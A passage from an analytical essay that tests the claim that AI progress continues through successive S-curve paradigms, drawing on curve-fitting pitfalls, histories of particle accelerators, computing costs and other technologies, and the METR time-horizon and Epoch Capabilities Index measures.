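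The best-known comparison from real research is a 2015 study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin of 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, two (8 per cent) did.

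A fall that steep is consistent with researchers having previously chosen their main outcome after seeing the data. But nobody assigned trials to registration at random, and other things changed over the same decades. Ordinary care for heart disease improved, which left less room for a new treatment to show a benefit, and researchers may have found the most effective treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some rival explanations, such as a change in industry sponsorship or in the use of placebos, but comparing two periods cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes between them. The 2011 simulation is firmer evidence that flexibility can create false results, and the trials suggest that it may have done so on a large scale.

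Preregistration, the practice of publishing hypotheses and methods before seeing the data, also has a weaker record than its logic suggests. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, observed that it had spread despite a lack of evidence that it prevents bias. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (2025) compared 100 preregistered reviews with their plans. All departed from the plan, at a median of nine points, and most departures went unmentioned. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, accepts that preregistration somewhat limits analysts' freedom but argues that it does not change their incentives.

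Writing down a criterion in advance may not change how predictable results feel. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a study in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed to them. The answers had practically no correlation (−0.01) with whether the researchers had preregistered. This is a fair objection to recommending advance criteria as a cure for hindsight bias. It matters less for a test of the stacked S-curve thesis, because a third person can compare the outcome with what both sides wrote, even if both still feel that they had expected it.

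### The choices open to someone joining curves

Post-hoc stitching means choosing, after the fact, which curves to join and where, so that they form one smooth trend. It gives the analyst at least as many free choices as the psychology simulation did.

The analyst first chooses which measure of progress to use. Suppose each of ten available measures has a 20 per cent chance of staying on trend through a two-year slowdown by luck alone. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Real measures tend to move together, which lowers the figure, but an analyst can raise it by designing a new measure after the event. Some measures of AI capability were created after many of the models they score.

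Then the analyst must decide where one curve stops and the next begins. Fifteen models in order of release can be split into five consecutive groups in 1,001 ways. Some splits will look absurd, but analysts have no agreed rule for choosing among the rest.

What counts as a paradigm is also open to interpretation. An analyst can call reasoning training a new paradigm and say that a successor has recently arrived, or call it a late stage of the language-model paradigm and say that this paradigm has lasted longer than some people expected. An analyst who is free to choose either description can report success in both cases.

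The least visible choice is which technologies to include. Suppose that six technologies level off, and that three get a successor on time while the other three wait for decades. People who write about long-run progress will find the first three more interesting. A reader who starts by considering every frequency of on-time successors equally likely can apply a standard rule: after s successes in n cases, the chance of another is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the reader has heard only of the three successes, the rule gives an 80 per cent chance that the next successor will come on time. With all six cases, the chance is 50 per cent.

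### Fifteen models and five curves

A close fit between a stack of S-curves and the historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the stack has many adjustable parameters. Each logistic curve has three: the ceiling L, the early growth rate k and the inflection point t₀. Five curves therefore have 15 parameters, as many as there are points in a dataset of scores for 15 models.

Suppose, for example, that three models released a year apart score 10, 20 and 35. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 80 passes exactly through all three points. If the last score had been 30, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 40 would have fitted just as well.

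| Three yearly scores | Ceiling of the curve that fits them exactly | Score the curve gives for the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 40 | 36 |
| 10, 20, 35 | 80 | 52 |
| 10, 20, 38 | 200 | 66 |

The fit is perfect in every row, so it is no evidence for the ceiling. An error of three points in the last score could more than double the ceiling.

If an analyst divides 15 models into five groups of three, a separate logistic curve will pass exactly through each group, as long as the scores within it rise by a shrinking percentage, as they do here. The plot will then appear to show five successive paradigms, even if there were a different number or none. If the analyst instead adds the curves together, as Jin and colleagues do, an exact fit is not guaranteed, because ceilings and growth rates must stay positive, but there are still no points left over to check the result. A straight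 line on a logarithmic plot has only two parameters, so checking whether it passes close to all 15 points is a test it could easily fail.

An analyst fitting a stack of curves can limit this freedom by giving the paradigms a common shape. In the regular model of the previous section, every curve has the same step, spacing and width, so any number of curves needs only five parameters: those three, one ceiling and one starting date. With 15 models, there are then ten more data points than parameters. But the fit will usually look worse, and an analyst who then gives one poorly fitting paradigm its own width or date starts to lose that advantage.

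### A list of landmarks, counted again

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, by Scott Alexander, lists landmarks from neural networks in the 1950s to chatbots (2022) and reasoning models (2024). From 2010 onwards, the intervals between landmarks shrink from seven years to five and then two, which suggests that the next may be close.

The dates mark different kinds of events. The transformer is dated to its invention in 2017, but the last two entries are dated roughly to when the techniques reached widely used products. Researchers were training systems on human preferences by 2017, and a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, appeared in January 2022.

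Another list might count only new kinds of network and the basic methods of training them, leaving out refinements to language models that are already trained. That list would drop 2022 and 2024 and add 1986 and 1997. In 1986, a paper popularized backpropagation, the algorithm still used to train nearly all neural networks. In 1997, researchers introduced long short-term memory, a network design that dominated language processing before the transformer.

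| List | Dates | Years between entries | Years from the last entry to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's, with neural networks dated to 1958 | 1958, 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022, 2024 | 9, 43, 7, 5, 2 | 2 |
| The same techniques, with the last two dated by early research | 1958, 1967, 2010, 2017, 2017, 2022 | 9, 43, 7, 0, 5 | 4 |
| Networks and basic training methods | 1958, 1967, 1986, 1997, 2010, 2017 | 9, 19, 11, 13, 7 | 9 |

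The average interval hardly differs between the lists, at 13.2, 12.8 and 11.8 years. The apparent acceleration varies much more from list to list. In the third list the intervals range from seven to 19 years with no steady trend, and the current interval is already longer than the previous one. Alexander could reasonably object that chatbots and reasoning models changed what AI could do more than long short-term memory did. That would be a good reason to rank landmarks by their effect on capability, but he would then have to apply the same rule to the multi-layer perceptron of 1967.

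The choice of dates also affects Alexander's forecast. He relies on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan has a median remaining life equal to its current age. In its usual form, if a years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of waiting more than x further years is a/(a + x). The transformer is nine years old, so Alexander gets a median wait of nine more years for an advance on that scale and a 25 per cent chance of one within three. The same formula gives a 25 per cent chance that the wait will exceed 27 years, which he does not mention. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gets a 25 per cent chance within about five years. Someone who traces deep learning to backpropagation in 1986 would get the same chance within about 13 years. If reasoning training in 2024 was itself an advance on the transformer's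 scale, there is a 25 per cent chance of another within eight months. Alexander regards the rule as an upper bound because the number of researchers is growing fast, but the forecast still depends on which date he counts from.

The physicist Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of technological singularity forecasts, ran into the same difficulty on a much larger scale. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) collected thirteen lists of milestones running from the Big Bang to the present. To turn them into a growth curve, Modis had to treat the milestones as equally important, so that closer spacing meant faster change. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve and preferred the logistic, on which the rate of change had already reached its maximum. Kurzweil has used similar lists to argue that change will go on accelerating. Both arguments depend heavily on the assumption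 of equal importance, which is doubtful because people remember recent events in more detail. Someone who lists every notable language model since 2020 but only one event per decade before 1990 will find an acceleration even if the underlying rate never changed.

### When a trend found afterwards is real

None of this shows that the past trend in AI is an illusion. A pattern can be real even if nobody noticed it until later, and it is sensible to learn from outcomes. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this with an urn containing red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws two red balls and two blue ones, replacing each, and then draws a third blue one. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball would be blue was 50 per cent before the fifth draw and is 57 per cent after it. Someone who raises their estimate accordingly is learning from the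 outcome, but they would show hindsight bias if they claimed to have given blue 57 per cent before the fifth draw.

Learning and hindsight bias can occur together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment in which people who learned facts about some objects misremembered their earlier guesses, but also made better estimates for objects they had not seen. A person who wrongly believes that the transformer was predictable in 2016 may still have learned something useful about how AI advances. Likewise, if several new paradigms arrived on time, that should raise anyone's expectation that another will, provided the sample includes the ones that came late.

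An analyst can also check a trend against data that played no part in finding it, for example by fitting the curve only to models released before some past date and comparing its predictions with the scores of later models. This catches many bad fits, but an analyst who already knows the later scores may choose a type of curve or a cut-off date that happens to work. A series the analyst has never seen provides a better test, and results from future models provide a better one still, because nobody can have seen them.

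The scores of 10, 20 and 38 from the earlier table lie exactly on an S-curve with a ceiling of 200, but they are also close to a doubling every year. In the fourth year, the S-curve predicts 66 and the doubling predicts about 80. If the result is 66, a proponent of stacked curves could say afterwards that a second paradigm has begun and will soon lift the scores, but that adds three parameters to explain a single disappointing result. If the same person had predicted in year three that a new paradigm would bring the next score to 80, a score of 80 would have supported the claim and 66 would have counted against it.

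## Records from other technologies: how often a successor came, and how late

Particle accelerators are the closest thing to a completed test of the stacked S-curve thesis. By the 1970s physicists had plotted four decades of exponential growth in accelerator energy and credited it to a succession of technologies. By the early 1980s they were asking in print how long the growth could last. It then slowed sharply, so readers can now compare what the physicists wrote with what happened.

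### The Livingston chart

An accelerator uses electric fields to drive charged particles to high energies so that physicists can study what their collisions produce. Physicists measure these energies in electronvolts (eV), where one eV is the energy an electron gains in moving through a potential difference of one volt. MeV, GeV and TeV stand for a million, a billion and a trillion eV.

In a 1954 book, M. Stanley Livingston, who had helped build the first cyclotron, published a graph of accelerator energies over time. According to Symmetry's *Livingston plot*, he noted that advances in technology raised the record energy tenfold every six years. That is a doubling about every 22 months, which *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* (beamjockey, 2009) compares with the 24 months of Moore's law.

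Several kinds of machine produced the line, each with its own limit. Panofsky and Breidenbach (1998) explain the main ones in *Accelerators and Detectors*. The earliest accelerators pushed particles once through a large voltage and could not get beyond about 10 MeV. The cyclotron used a magnetic field to send particles round in circles, so that a smaller voltage could push them many times. Every circuit had to take the same time, but near the speed of light the circuits take longer and the particles fall out of step with the voltage.

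In the 1940s Edwin McMillan and Vladimir Veksler independently worked out how to keep particles in step with the accelerating field. Their discovery led to the synchrotron, which strengthens its magnetic field as the particles gain energy to hold them on a ring of fixed size. The next idea, strong focusing, used alternating magnets to squeeze the beam, so designers could build much larger rings with narrower and cheaper magnets. Colliders came after that, and they fire two beams at each other instead of one beam at a stationary target.

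Wolfgang Panofsky, the director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, conceded in *High Energy Physics Horizons* (1973) that the growth "cannot go on forever" but saw no sign of it slowing, provided that funding held up. He also noted that a new machine took about ten years from proposal to completion, while keeping to the trend required a tenfold increase every six years, so laboratories had to plan the next machine before they had learned anything from the last.

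### What physicists asked in the early 1980s

Eight years later, in *Accelerator R/D in the U.S. High Energy Physics Program*, the accelerator physicist Maury Tigner (1981) described the chart in almost the same terms as the stacked S-curve thesis, with each technology levelling off and giving way to another. But he also asked whether any research at the time could start the next line on the chart. He named some candidates, including laser acceleration, but thought it would be "a gross overstatement" to call the path clear. The best magnets he could foresee would give a little under 500 MeV per metre of machine, and the breakthrough he wanted had to exceed 1,000 MeV per metre without costing much more to build.

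Cost worried him most. Over fifty years, accelerator energies had risen about ten-million-fold, while the cost per unit of energy had fallen about a million-fold. A frontier machine therefore cost roughly ten times as much as it had fifty years earlier. Even if inventors did as well in future as they had in the past, accelerators would take a growing share of the field's money.

Panofsky had also become more doubtful. In *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?*, a talk given two years after Tigner's, Panofsky (1983) said the great question was how long, or whether, the exponential could be sustained. He said that cost rose with the square of the collision energy for stationary-target machines and electron-positron rings, and in proportion to it for proton colliders. No known technology was expected to lower the cost per unit of energy as machines grew, though falling unit costs had sustained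 the exponential until then.

Panofsky also gave a reason to distrust his own pessimism. Near the end of the Second World War, Luis Alvarez argued that linear proton accelerators would displace circular ones, because a cyclotron's cost rose with the cube of its energy while a linear machine's cost rose only in proportion to its energy. He was right about the machines that existed, but his prediction failed because the designers of circular machines then invented phase stability and strong focusing. Panofsky observed that anyone who argues from scaling laws assumes that nobody will invent anything basic. The case illustrates Lizka's point about unseen ways around an obstacle.

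Panofsky nevertheless expected room for only a few more proton colliders of the familiar type. After those, either a new technology would take over or the drive to higher energies would end. His example was a laboratory with a 20 TeV beam, which enthusiasts had suggested could cost $750 million, or about $40 per MeV. At $500 per MeV, it would have cost $10 billion, and he doubted that anyone could afford a big step if the cost stayed near that rate.

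### The cancelled successor and the late one

The United States began building a machine with two 20 TeV beams, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in Texas. Anderson, in *Accelerator Planners Worry That SSC May Be A Hard Act To Follow*, reported an estimated cost of $7 billion in 1990. That is $350 per MeV of beam energy, much closer to Panofsky's pessimistic figure than to the optimistic one, even after allowing for seven years of inflation. Many scientists already feared that the SSC would be the last machine of its kind.

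Tigner (1993), in *Is There a Future for High Energy Accelerators?*, thought physicists could already imagine machines for the next tenfold step beyond the SSC, and mainly doubted the steps after that. Congress cancelled the SSC the same year, so the succession stopped at a machine already under construction, one or two steps earlier than the experts had expected. Shiltsev (2012), in *High Energy Particle Colliders*, reports that the Soviet Union's equivalent project, a 6 TeV proton collider, had ended in 1991.

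That left the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, with a design energy of 14 TeV per collision. It was built in a tunnel made for an electron collider, and Panofsky had guessed in 1983 that a collider of this kind would be. Its planners aimed for 2005. According to beamjockey, its beams reached 1.18 TeV each on 30 November 2009, taking the record from the Tevatron, the collider at Fermilab near Chicago that had held it since the 1980s.

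Measuring the shortfall requires a trend line fitted before most of it occurred. King fitted one at the end of the 1990s in *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale*. The collision energy of proton machines rises tenfold every 13 years on this line, following log₁₀(E) = (Y − 1984)/13, where E is the energy in TeV in year Y. The table compares the line with the record-holding machine. It generously credits the LHC with its full design energy from 2010, although the LHC began at half of that.

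| Year | Collision energy on King's line | Record-holder | Line divided by record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2 TeV | Tevatron, 1.8 TeV | 1.1 |
| 1999 | 14 TeV | Tevatron, 1.8 TeV | 8 |
| 2010 | 100 TeV | LHC, 14 TeV | 7 |
| 2026 | 1,700 TeV | LHC, 14 TeV | 120 |

The LHC raised the energy record nearly eightfold, but this took 22 years, compared with 12 on the old trend. The later a machine comes, the larger the increase it needs to stay on the trend, so one that came after 22 years would have needed to reach about 88 TeV. No larger collider has followed the LHC. *Ultimate Limits of Future Colliders (2022)* describes a "noticeable slow-down" in the energy frontier over the previous couple of decades.

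Building the SSC would have kept the trend alive only until about 2005, when King's line would have passed its 40 TeV. Without an even larger machine after it, the record in 2026 would still be about one-fortieth of the energy on the line.

Tigner (2001), in *Does Accelerator-Based Particle Physics Have a Future?*, held that the technical limits on proton machines lay beyond hundreds of TeV and blamed the slowdown on economic and social causes. In forty years the frontier energy had risen almost 2,000-fold, but the cost per unit of collision energy had fallen only tenfold, so a new facility cost about 200 times as much before adjusting for inflation. He thought a $1 billion Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) might well have survived.

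King's article also proposed a schedule of successors: an electron–positron collider for 2009–11, a 4 TeV muon collider for 2012, a proton collider of 200–400 TeV for 2014–18, and two larger muon colliders for the 2020s and 2041. Nobody has built any of them. King offered the schedule only to show that the old pace was plausible, so it isn't a failed forecast. But it does suggest that a long list of candidates, such as the twenty or more that Kurzweil once counted as possible successors to Moore's law, gives little assurance that one will arrive.

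Accelerators kept improving in other ways. Shiltsev notes that luminosity, which governs how often particles collide, rose more than a million-fold in fifty years, and that several laboratories built lower-energy machines to study rare events in detail. Physicists had sound reasons for this, but a forecaster who had predicted higher energies and then cited luminosity would have been changing the metric.

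### One machine on three scales

The energy on the Livingston chart is an unusual quantity. When a moving proton hits one at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, and only a small part is available for making new particles. When two equal beams meet head-on, all of it is available. To compare colliders with older machines, the chart assigns each collider the energy that a single beam would need in order to produce the same collision against a stationary proton. If E is the collision energy and m the mass of a proton, this equivalent energy is

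E² / (2mc²), where mc² is about 0.94 GeV.

For the LHC, squaring the collision energy of 14,000 GeV and dividing by 1.88 GeV gives about 100 million GeV, or 10¹⁷ eV. Because the collision energy is squared, every tenfold gain in it becomes a hundredfold gain on the chart. Shiltsev's example with 1,000 GeV beams shows how much the choice of scale matters.

| Measure | One beam on a stationary target | Two beams head-on | Gain from colliding |
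|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of each beam | 1,000 GeV | 1,000 GeV | none |
| Collision energy | 43 GeV | 2,000 GeV | 46-fold |
| Equivalent energy on the chart | 1,000 GeV | 2.1 million GeV | 2,100-fold |

The collider would not count as progress on the first measure, but it is one of the great successes of the series on the third. Collision energy is the fairest of these measures for most purposes, although Panofsky and Breidenbach prefer to go further and divide a proton's energy by about six, because each collision takes place between smaller particles inside the protons. In *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019), AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, converted the whole chart to beam energy and collision energy. It found no sudden jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress on either measure.

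The chart's scale isn't misleading as long as the slope is converted too. Tenfold every six years on the chart is tenfold every twelve years in collision energy, close to King's figure of 13 years. Someone who applies the six-year rate directly to the Tevatron's 1.8 TeV will expect more than 8,000 TeV by 2010 and conclude that the LHC fell short by a factor of 600. The mistake is easy to make. Symmetry reprinted the chart without explaining its units and had to add a correction.

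Experts who agreed on the slope of the collider trend could still disagree about whether a machine was on it. In *High Energy Colliders*, Palmer and Gallardo drew a line through the proton machines since 1930 that rose about 33-fold a decade on the chart's scale. They concluded that an LHC in 2005 would "almost exactly continue this trend" and that the SSC would have been ten years early. King judged the LHC, with the same planned date, to be below the trend because it needed 42 TeV to be on his line in 2005.

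The two lines have nearly identical slopes, rising tenfold every 6.6 and 6.5 years on the chart's scale. One line is higher than the other because Palmer and Gallardo started from the rectifier generators of 1930, while King used only colliders. A test of whether progress has returned to the old trend line therefore needs an agreed starting value as well as a slope. By 2026 both lines give the same result, because the LHC's collision energy would be about forty times too low even on Palmer and Gallardo's line.

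### Kurzweil's computing series

Computing is the stronger case for the thesis. Kurzweil's series tracks how many calculations per second $1,000 will buy, across electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he estimated that the doubling time was three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and one year at the time of writing.

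He had arranged those five paradigms in hindsight, but he predicted the sixth. He wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional molecular computing would replace it, with carbon nanotube circuits as his preferred candidate. This is a much better claim than a general prediction that some successor will appear, because it specifies a measure, a successor and a date.

*The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), by the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi, disputed the evidence for Moore's law. Tuomi showed that people used the name for several different claims, about the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of processors or the price of computing, and moved between them without checking each against data. He concluded that the common versions had not held over the preceding decades. Kurzweil replied that growth is still exponential if the doubling takes longer, and that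 the right measure was the price of computation, which depends only partly on transistor counts.

Kurzweil made the stronger case on whether computing had grown exponentially. Tuomi's criticism still matters for a test, because doubling every year for a decade gives a result 32 times as large as doubling every two years. The growth rate also changed over time. The economist William Nordhaus, who compiled his own record of computing performance in 2007, found a major break around the Second World War, with much faster progress after it.

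Later data suggest slower growth. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examined 470 graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on, released between 2006 and 2021. The number of calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or six times in the 15 years. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, it would have doubled 15 times and ended about 500 times higher than it did.

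Two of Nvidia's top consumer chips bring the comparison closer to the present. The figures are the company's own specifications and launch prices.

| | RTX 4090 (October 2022) | RTX 5090 (January 2025) | Change per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $1,599 | $1,999 | – |
| Trillions of standard 32-bit calculations per second | 83 | 105 | almost none |
| Trillions of low-precision AI operations per second | 1,321 | 3,352 | doubled |

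Price-performance did not improve over the 27 months by the first measure, but it doubled by the second. This is partly because the newer chip's figure counts operations on lower-precision numbers, which are easier to perform and which AI systems can often use. Both measures are valid, but Kurzweil's "calculations" did not specify a precision, since nobody in 2001 had much reason to care. Anyone who repeats his test now has to choose a precision already knowing the results.

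The sixth paradigm, three-dimensional molecular computing, has not replaced silicon integrated circuits, which still do nearly all the world's computing in 2026. Manufacturers stack memory and processors in layers, so a generous judge might count the three-dimensional part as a success, but the molecular part has not arrived. Researchers at MIT built a working microprocessor from carbon nanotubes in 2019, but it had only about 14,000 transistors, when commercial chips had billions.

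The series supports a moderate form of the thesis. Performance per dollar kept growing exponentially for many decades, through several changes of technology, but growth slowed from Kurzweil's annual doubling, and the successor he named did not take over when he expected. A forecast of one doubling every three years would have done well on Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's data, but a forecast of yearly doubling would have been too high.

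### Records that stopped

People may remember accelerators and computing because one ended badly and the other went well, so a broader sample should help. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collected eleven long series and identified 18 plateaus by eye, with an average length of 21 years. Seven of the series show the variety.

| Record | Start of each plateau, with its length |
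|---|---|
| Land speed | 1909 (12 years), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
| Height of structures | 1963 (46) |
| Superconducting temperature | 1988 (27) |
| Altitude reached by people | 1935 (16), 1970 (53 by 2023, and continuing) |
| Length of bridge spans | 1937 (45) |
| Intensity of artificial light | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Capacity of optical fibre over distance | 1985 (5) |

Half of the 18 plateaus lasted 19 years or more, and 12 lasted more than ten years. At least three were still going when the data ended, so their full lengths must exceed those listed.

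These figures don't contradict Scott Alexander's claim about a few months of confusion, although they seem to count against it. AI Impacts searched for examples of progress stopping rather than sampling technologies at random, so its list can't be used to estimate how often progress stops or how likely a given paradigm is to be followed promptly by another. The list also leaves out short interruptions. Its shortest plateau is five years, and a six-month gap wouldn't be noticeable on a graph that covers a century. The list does show that stalls long enough to be visible on such a graph often last for decades.

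Judging by eye has its own problems, because careful observers can evidently look at the same history and place the slowdown in different decades. For accelerators, which are on the list, AI Impacts saw progress slow for five years from 1935 and for twenty years from 1960. It marked no slowdown after 1990, when Shiltsev and Tigner both place it. Panofsky described steady exponential growth in 1973, during the twenty years that AI Impacts considered slow. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of data points.

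What counts as a recovery can be just as uncertain. The record temperature for superconductivity began to rise again in 2015, when physicists found that hydrogen sulphide conducts without resistance at about −70 °C under about one and a half million times atmospheric pressure. This was a breakthrough for theorists, but the plateau continued for engineers who wanted to make cables, because the material needed such high pressure.

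Light intensity is the opposite case. Lasers raised the record by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and then progress stopped for 19. The gain was so large that intensity still nearly doubled every year on average over the full 35 years. A test of the long-run average would therefore have passed, while a test with a maximum gap of five years would have failed by 1981.

The plateau lengths are hard to apply directly to AI, because bridges and tractors change slowly, while AI laboratories release new models every few months. The ratio of time stalled to time growing may transfer a little better. The periods of progress in AI Impacts' list averaged 20 years, about as long as the plateaus. If AI followed the same pattern, a paradigm that had driven progress for four years might give way to a stall of about four. This is a rough guess, and probably a pessimistic one, since every series on the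 list was chosen because its progress had stopped.

### A faster aircraft that nobody bought

A stall does not prove that engineers have run out of ideas. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to jets, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. The SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, set that record in July 1976, and it has stood for fifty years. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander blames the stall on the limits of the last type of engine and a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better.

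Much faster flight was physically possible. In 1967 a pilot had already flown the X-15, a rocket plane, at more than 7,200 km/h. It did not compete for the same record because it was dropped from a bomber instead of taking off under its own power. In 2004 NASA flew a small unpiloted craft with an air-breathing engine at nearly ten times the speed of sound. Neither led to a faster aircraft in regular service. Satellites took over much of the reconnaissance work, and few other customers needed such speed enough to pay for it.

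Alexander suggests that a smart economist could have predicted this. The same economist might also have predicted what happened with accelerators, where Tigner also found that the obstacle was the budget. In both cases the successor had to work, and someone had to want it at the price. An argument that AI researchers have plenty of ideas to try addresses only whether a successor will work. Whether anyone will pay for it depends on whether the next step brings in enough money to justify its cost, and that can change even while the research is going well.

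### Technologies that improve in steps

The marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis looked for S-curves more systematically in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), which traced 14 technologies in the markets for computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. They defined each technology by the scientific principle it relied on, because they thought earlier writers had defined technologies partly by the S-curves those writers wanted to find.

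Few of the technologies followed a single S-curve. Most improved in steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by a sharp rise. Rival technologies could also overtake each other several times or never, whereas in the textbook account the new technology starts out worse and overtakes the old one once.

This undermines a common way of spotting the end of a paradigm. If a technology can stand still for years and then leap, a flat stretch does not prove that it has reached its ceiling, and a recovery does not have to come from a new paradigm. So when an AI measure stalls and then rises again, a successor may not be the cause. A test is simpler if it counts the gap in the tracked metric, regardless of which technology ended it.

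Sood and Tellis's sample is better evidence about plateaus within a single technology than about plateaus across a whole field. While one kind of printer stood still, another could be improving, so a buyer who always chose the best printer would have seen smoother progress. The steps they found are therefore a reason to expect irregular progress, but they overstate how long the frontier will stay flat. Their four markets were also all in electronics, with many competing firms and eager customers. Accelerators and record-breaking aircraft had neither, which may be why their stalls lasted so long.

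### Late successors without a gap

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied how quickly new tools for printing circuit patterns onto silicon chips displaced old ones in ten transitions between 1972 and 2009. They argued that the speed of each transition depended on the merits of the new tool, on whether the things it relied on, such as light sources, masks and chemical coatings, were ready, and on whether improvements in those same things could prolong the life of the old tool.

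| | Old tool has little room to improve | Old tool has much room to improve |
|---|---|---|
| **New tool's supporting parts are ready** | Fast replacement | Both coexist for some time |
| **New tool's supporting parts are not ready** | A long wait, then fast replacement | Slowest replacement |

The ten transitions fitted this scheme well, but they are a small sample from one industry, and the authors already knew how each one had turned out when they classified it.

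The next tools are a good example of the bottom right-hand corner. Extreme ultraviolet lithography uses light of a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres instead of 193, so it can print finer lines. In the late 1990s the industry hoped to use it within about a decade, but chipmakers began volume production with it only around 2019, partly because the light source took many years to become powerful enough.

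Chips kept improving while manufacturers waited for the successor. Manufacturers put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image, and printed each layer in several passes, so the old light kept producing smaller features long after its expected end. Although the successor was more than ten years late, a metric such as transistors per chip showed no gap of that length.

A late successor need not break the trend that the stacked S-curve thesis predicts, because pressure on an old technology can uncover improvements that nobody had needed before. That also means Alexander's expectation that laboratories would quickly turn to new ideas once scaling stopped working may be too simple. They might spend years extending the old method first, while a new one is ready in principle but lacks the tools, data or chips it needs to replace the old one. A forecaster can use Adner and Kapoor's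 sample to learn what makes a replacement slow, but not to estimate how long a gap in performance would last, because they measured how fast customers switched, and customers can switch slowly while the product keeps getting better.

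## AI capability measures across the move from pretraining to reasoning training

The best-known measures of AI capability cover one change of paradigm, from pretraining to reasoning training. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest pretrained model, in March 2023. It previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and released the full version that December. If the stacked S-curve thesis is right about AI, a tracked metric should have kept its slope between those two models or recovered it soon afterwards. Two metrics go back far enough to check this. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests.

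### Why ordinary benchmarks run out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because models learn to answer nearly all the questions. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone studying speech recognition scores in 2013. That person might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

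A benchmark score may therefore level off even while a model's ability keeps rising. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year and the score follows a logistic curve, giving 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent in successive years. The yearly gain in score falls from 23 points to 3, although ability rises at a constant rate. An analyst who used this benchmark to track progress would wrongly conclude that the paradigm had ended, because the score was nearing 100 per cent.

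### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, gets round this by using the time people take on a task as a common scale of difficulty. It gives skilled professionals and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest of its three task collections has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, and the hardest has research problems meant to take an expert eight hours or more.

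METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks in the version METR introduced in January 2026, typically with about four human attempts each. METR had no usable human times for 29 per cent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Each model attempts every task six times according to METR, or about eight times according to *METR Time Horizons*, Epoch AI's summary of the method.

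METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% time horizon the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). With β at 0.6, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

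This is the same logistic formula as the S-curve, but with task length in place of calendar time, so fitting it requires no assumption about how fast models improve. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit does not use release dates. METR found the exponential growth on its chart by plotting the horizons against those dates.

### How Epoch combines benchmarks

The ECI uses a similar curve but has no human times. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

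1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from a large table of published scores. With a set to 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88 per cent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent.

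The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model and a middle one share an easy benchmark, and the middle one and a new one share a hard benchmark, the old and new models can be compared through the middle one. The series can therefore continue after a benchmark saturates, provided that other benchmarks overlap with it in the models they cover. The index draws on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, but most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, so the overlaps are thin.

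Epoch can choose any zero and unit for the ECI. It first gave GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, a score of 2.7 and later rescaled that to 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 20 per cent more capable than one at 125. Nguyen and Fithian say the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside quantity such as human time, but this makes its numbers harder to interpret.

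### From GPT-4 to the autumn of 2026

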